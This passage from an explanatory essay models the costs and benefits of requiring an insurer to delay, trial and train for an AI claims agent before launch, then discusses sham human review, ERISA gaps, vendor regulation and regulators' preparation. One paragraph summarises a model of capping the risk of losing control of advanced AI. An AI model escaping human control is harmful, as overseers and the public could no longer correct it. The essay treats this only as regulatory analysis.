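| Total | $8.64 million | $9.6 million |

The condition has a net benefit of $0.96 million. Fewer errors are worth $160,000 a month for 20 months, or $3.2 million. The trial and training cost $0.8 million, and four months without the agent cost $1.44 million (4 × $360,000). The delay is the larger cost, although only the training would appear in a budget.

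### How far the estimates can be wrong

The total in either column is

*B* = (*T* − *d*) × (*S* − *N* × *e* × *h*) − *C*

where *T* is the period in months, *d* the delay, *S* the monthly saving, *N* the number of claims a month, *e* the extra error rate, *h* the cost of each error to the claimant, and *C* the cost of the condition.

To match the $8.64 million, the insurer with the condition must produce $9.44 million before paying for the training. Over 20 months that is $472,000 a month, which allows at most $128,000 of harm a month, or 320 wrongful denials. The condition is worthwhile only if extra errors fall below 0.32%. If they fall to 0.2%, the agent produces $520,000 a month and needs 18.15 months to reach $9.44 million, so the delay must stay under about 5.8 months. The other thresholds come from the same formula with one estimate changed at a time.

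| Estimate | Value used | The condition pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors with the condition | 0.2% | below 0.32% |
| Delay | 4 months | below 5.8 months |
| Cost of trial and training | $800,000 | below $1.76 million |
| Cost of a wrongful denial to the claimant | $400 | above $308 |
| Period over which the insurer uses the agent | 24 months | above 18 months |

The last row is the most awkward for AI because suppliers often replace their models within a year. If the insurer would get a new model within 18 months that cut the extra errors to 0.2% by itself, the regulator does better to impose no condition. To justify a condition, the regulator therefore needs some reason to think the errors will last, for instance that they come from gaps in the insurer's records, which would also affect a better model.

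Cost-benefit guidance for U.S. federal agencies also asks them to discount, or give less weight to later dollars. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the White House's Office of Management and Budget rescinded its 2023 guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7% a year. At 7%, the condition's advantage shrinks to about $0.73 million because its costs come before its benefits.

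A regulator unhappy with these margins should look first at shortening the delay, then at the training budget, because each month saved is worth $520,000. Reviewers can train while engineers connect the agent to the claim records, so the training may add nothing to the wait.

The insurer could also start small. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator facing a firm that may know more than it does and may ignore harm to others. People learn about a technology both by using it and by letting time pass. In the model, the best protection against bad surprises is a cap on how far use can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. If the invented insurer let its agent decide a quarter of claims during the four months, at the higher error rate, the total would rise by $360,000 to $9.96 million. The model assumes that nobody can scale a technology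 back once it has spread, but an insurer can do so if it has kept enough claims handlers.

### Why the insurer would not choose this itself

Launching immediately gives the insurer $600,000 a month for 24 months, or $14.4 million. With the condition, it gets $12 million over 20 months and pays $0.8 million for the trial and training, leaving $11.2 million. The condition therefore costs the insurer $3.2 million and reduces claimants' losses from $5.76 million to $1.6 million.

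The refused payments cancel out in the total but not in the insurer's accounts, so they strengthen its incentive to avoid the condition. If the wrongly refused claims were worth $500 each and nobody recovered the money, the insurer would be $8.4 million better off without the condition.

An insurer would bear more of this if everyone it wrongly refused complained, but few do. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, covers insurers that sell through the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov. They denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Customers appealed roughly 0.3% of those denials, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials appealed. At that 0.3% appeal rate, the invented insurer would receive about two appeals a month from its 600 extra wrongful denials. People who were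 wrongly denied probably appeal more often than people whose claim was a duplicate, but even ten times that rate would produce fewer than 20 appeals a month.

The regulator would not notice from the overall denial rate either. The marketplace insurers denied 19% of in-network claims on average, but individual insurers ranged from 3% to 36%, so an extra 0.6 percentage points would not stand out.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches the general version of this result. In its model, society does best to adopt a technology gradually while it learns about the risks, and firms that do not bear all of the damage adopt at the wrong pace. A uniform rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough to correct this. This fits the invented insurer's result, which is sensitive to its own error rate and savings.

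Firms may have reasons of their own to run a trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late (2026)* models a firm choosing whether to wait, run a pilot or deploy. Rapid progress makes AI more valuable, but it also gives the firm more reason to delay commitments that are hard to reverse, and a pilot is worth more if the firm learns something from it. The invented insurer would gladly pay for a trial that showed its agent overpaying hospitals, but it would have less reason to count the wrongful denials.

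If the insurer had to honour every claim it wrongly refused and pay at least $308 in compensation on each, it would adopt the condition even if no rule required it. This assumes that every error is found. A regulator who found only one in ten would have to charge the insurer about ten times as much for each.

### Training for show

Suppose the insurer buys the training, waits the four months and assigns reviewers to the agent's decisions, but the reviewers approve whatever they see. Extra errors stay at 0.6%. The total is 20 × $360,000 minus $800,000, or $6.4 million, which is $2.24 million worse than with no condition. If those are the only two possibilities, the regulator must be at least 70% sure that the reviewing will be real before imposing the condition.

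That is a high bar for the rules American states have been passing. From January 2027, Georgia will require a licensed health care provider to review and approve every adverse decision, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. In KFF Health News's *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz said that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a human to sign off but doesn't specify what that means. He added that people tend over time to accept the computer's suggestions.

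Some states have gone further. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that California requires insurers to assess their AI tools periodically for accuracy, and that Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect them at any time. In the invented case, an inspection that replaced sham reviews with real ones would be worth $3.2 million, four times the cost of the training.

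Inspectors have to do the job well, though. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons.

### A rival that the rule does not reach

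State insurance rules have a large gap. Many American employers pay their staff's medical claims themselves, and a federal law, ERISA, generally exempts these self-insured plans from state insurance law. KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in such plans.

Suppose a competitor outside the rule uses the same agent without the condition and takes some of the invented insurer's claims from the first day. Each 10% of claims that moves to the competitor reduces the total by $176,000. If all of them move, the total is $7.84 million, because the public gets the agent without the condition and the insurer has wasted $0.8 million. The condition is worth imposing as long as less than about 55% of the claims move.

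The insurer would complain long before then. If it lost 30% of its claims, its own gain would fall to $7.6 million, about half of the $14.4 million it could have had, while the total would still be $9.07 million. Its warnings about competitors could be accurate and still not be a good reason to drop the rule.

One way to close the gap is to regulate the vendors. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews a proposal by the law professor Jennifer Oliva for states to regulate coverage algorithms as products, somewhat as the Food and Drug Administration regulates high-risk medical devices. A vendor would have to validate its algorithm before selling it and monitor it afterwards, overseen by new state offices staffed with data scientists and other specialists. The same standard would apply whether the buyer was an insurer or a self-insured employer. Oliva accepts that courts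 might still apply ERISA's exemption, but the law would reach most other kinds of plan.

Oliva responds to the objection about innovation by arguing that it is a success if validation costs keep a clinically unsound algorithm off the market. Whether that holds in the invented case depends on the agent's error rate. The agent does more harm than good only if it wrongly denies more than an extra 1.5% of claims. At 0.6% it is flawed but still leaves people better off overall, and a rule expensive enough to drive it out would cost them $360,000 a month. Vendor testing would also not cover the reviewers, who work for the insurer.

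### Four months that nobody uses

Now suppose the regulator orders the four-month wait without a trial or training, intending to use the time to prepare, but then does nothing. The agent launches with the same errors. The total falls to 20 × $360,000, or $7.2 million, a loss of $1.44 million with no benefit in return.

If only this insurer benefits, the regulator's work in those months must cut extra errors to 0.42% to justify the delay. A smaller improvement can be enough if other insurers benefit too. A standard that cut extra errors from 0.6% to 0.5% would be worth $0.8 million at the first insurer, which is too little. It would be worth another $0.96 million at each later insurer that adopted it without waiting, so one later insurer would be enough to justify the delay.

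The same logic applies to the most advanced AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than a year. In a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. If the developer devoted all its computing power to safety, it would need at least 17.2 months to reduce the danger that far, and it has 30 months. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it were half as productive as assumed, the developer would need about 34 months and the regulator could not keep both promises.

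Koh and Sanguanmoo add that harm is probably easier to mitigate while a technology is still in limited use, so a regulator with a few months has most to gain from work that would be harder after launch.

- Testing: staff can set aside the old claims on which they will test each agent.
- Incident reporting: if the regulator decides what counts as a serious error and where to send the report, the second insurer can learn from the first one's mistakes.
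- Hiring inspectors: recruitment and training may take longer than the delay, so this has to start first.
- Writing standards: the regulator can settle what counts as a wrongful denial and how insurers must sample for it.

American insurance regulators have made some progress on overseeing AI. The NAIC, their national association, adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026, according to KFF. In March 2026 the NAIC began piloting a tool for examining insurers' AI, and states were using it in real examinations (NAIC, 2026). Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reports that 12 states were involved, with company surveys running until the end of September and a revised tool due for comment that month. On 4 December, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting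 and claims* that the state also wants insurers to be able to halt unauthorised AI actions. This work took three years, and most insurers did not wait for it, since 84% of the 93 companies in an NAIC survey were already using AI or machine learning.

The EU tightened its rules on medical devices and then gave manufacturers more time to have existing products certified again, but they largely wasted it. Applications under the main regulation rose from 1,661 in 2020 to 14,539 in 2023, and certificates from 180 to 4,873, according to figures reported by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The certifying organisations had expanded to meet the demand, but in November 2023 an EU coordination group warned that too few manufacturers were using the extra time (Al-Faruque, 2023, *MDCG raises alarm over lack of MDR, IVDR applications*).

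By March 2025 the certifiers were "screaming for work" and laying off staff, according to the consultant Gert Bos in Eglovitch (2025), *EU device expert warns manufacturers not to wait until the last minute*. He expected "big trouble" if everybody applied at the end. The extension had let manufacturers wait, so certifiers were losing staff they would need for the rush. The EU has now postponed its AI duties for deployers as well, partly because national authorities were not ready. Those authorities could avoid the same trouble by setting interim dates, so that some firms submit their assessments early and inspectors can practise on them.
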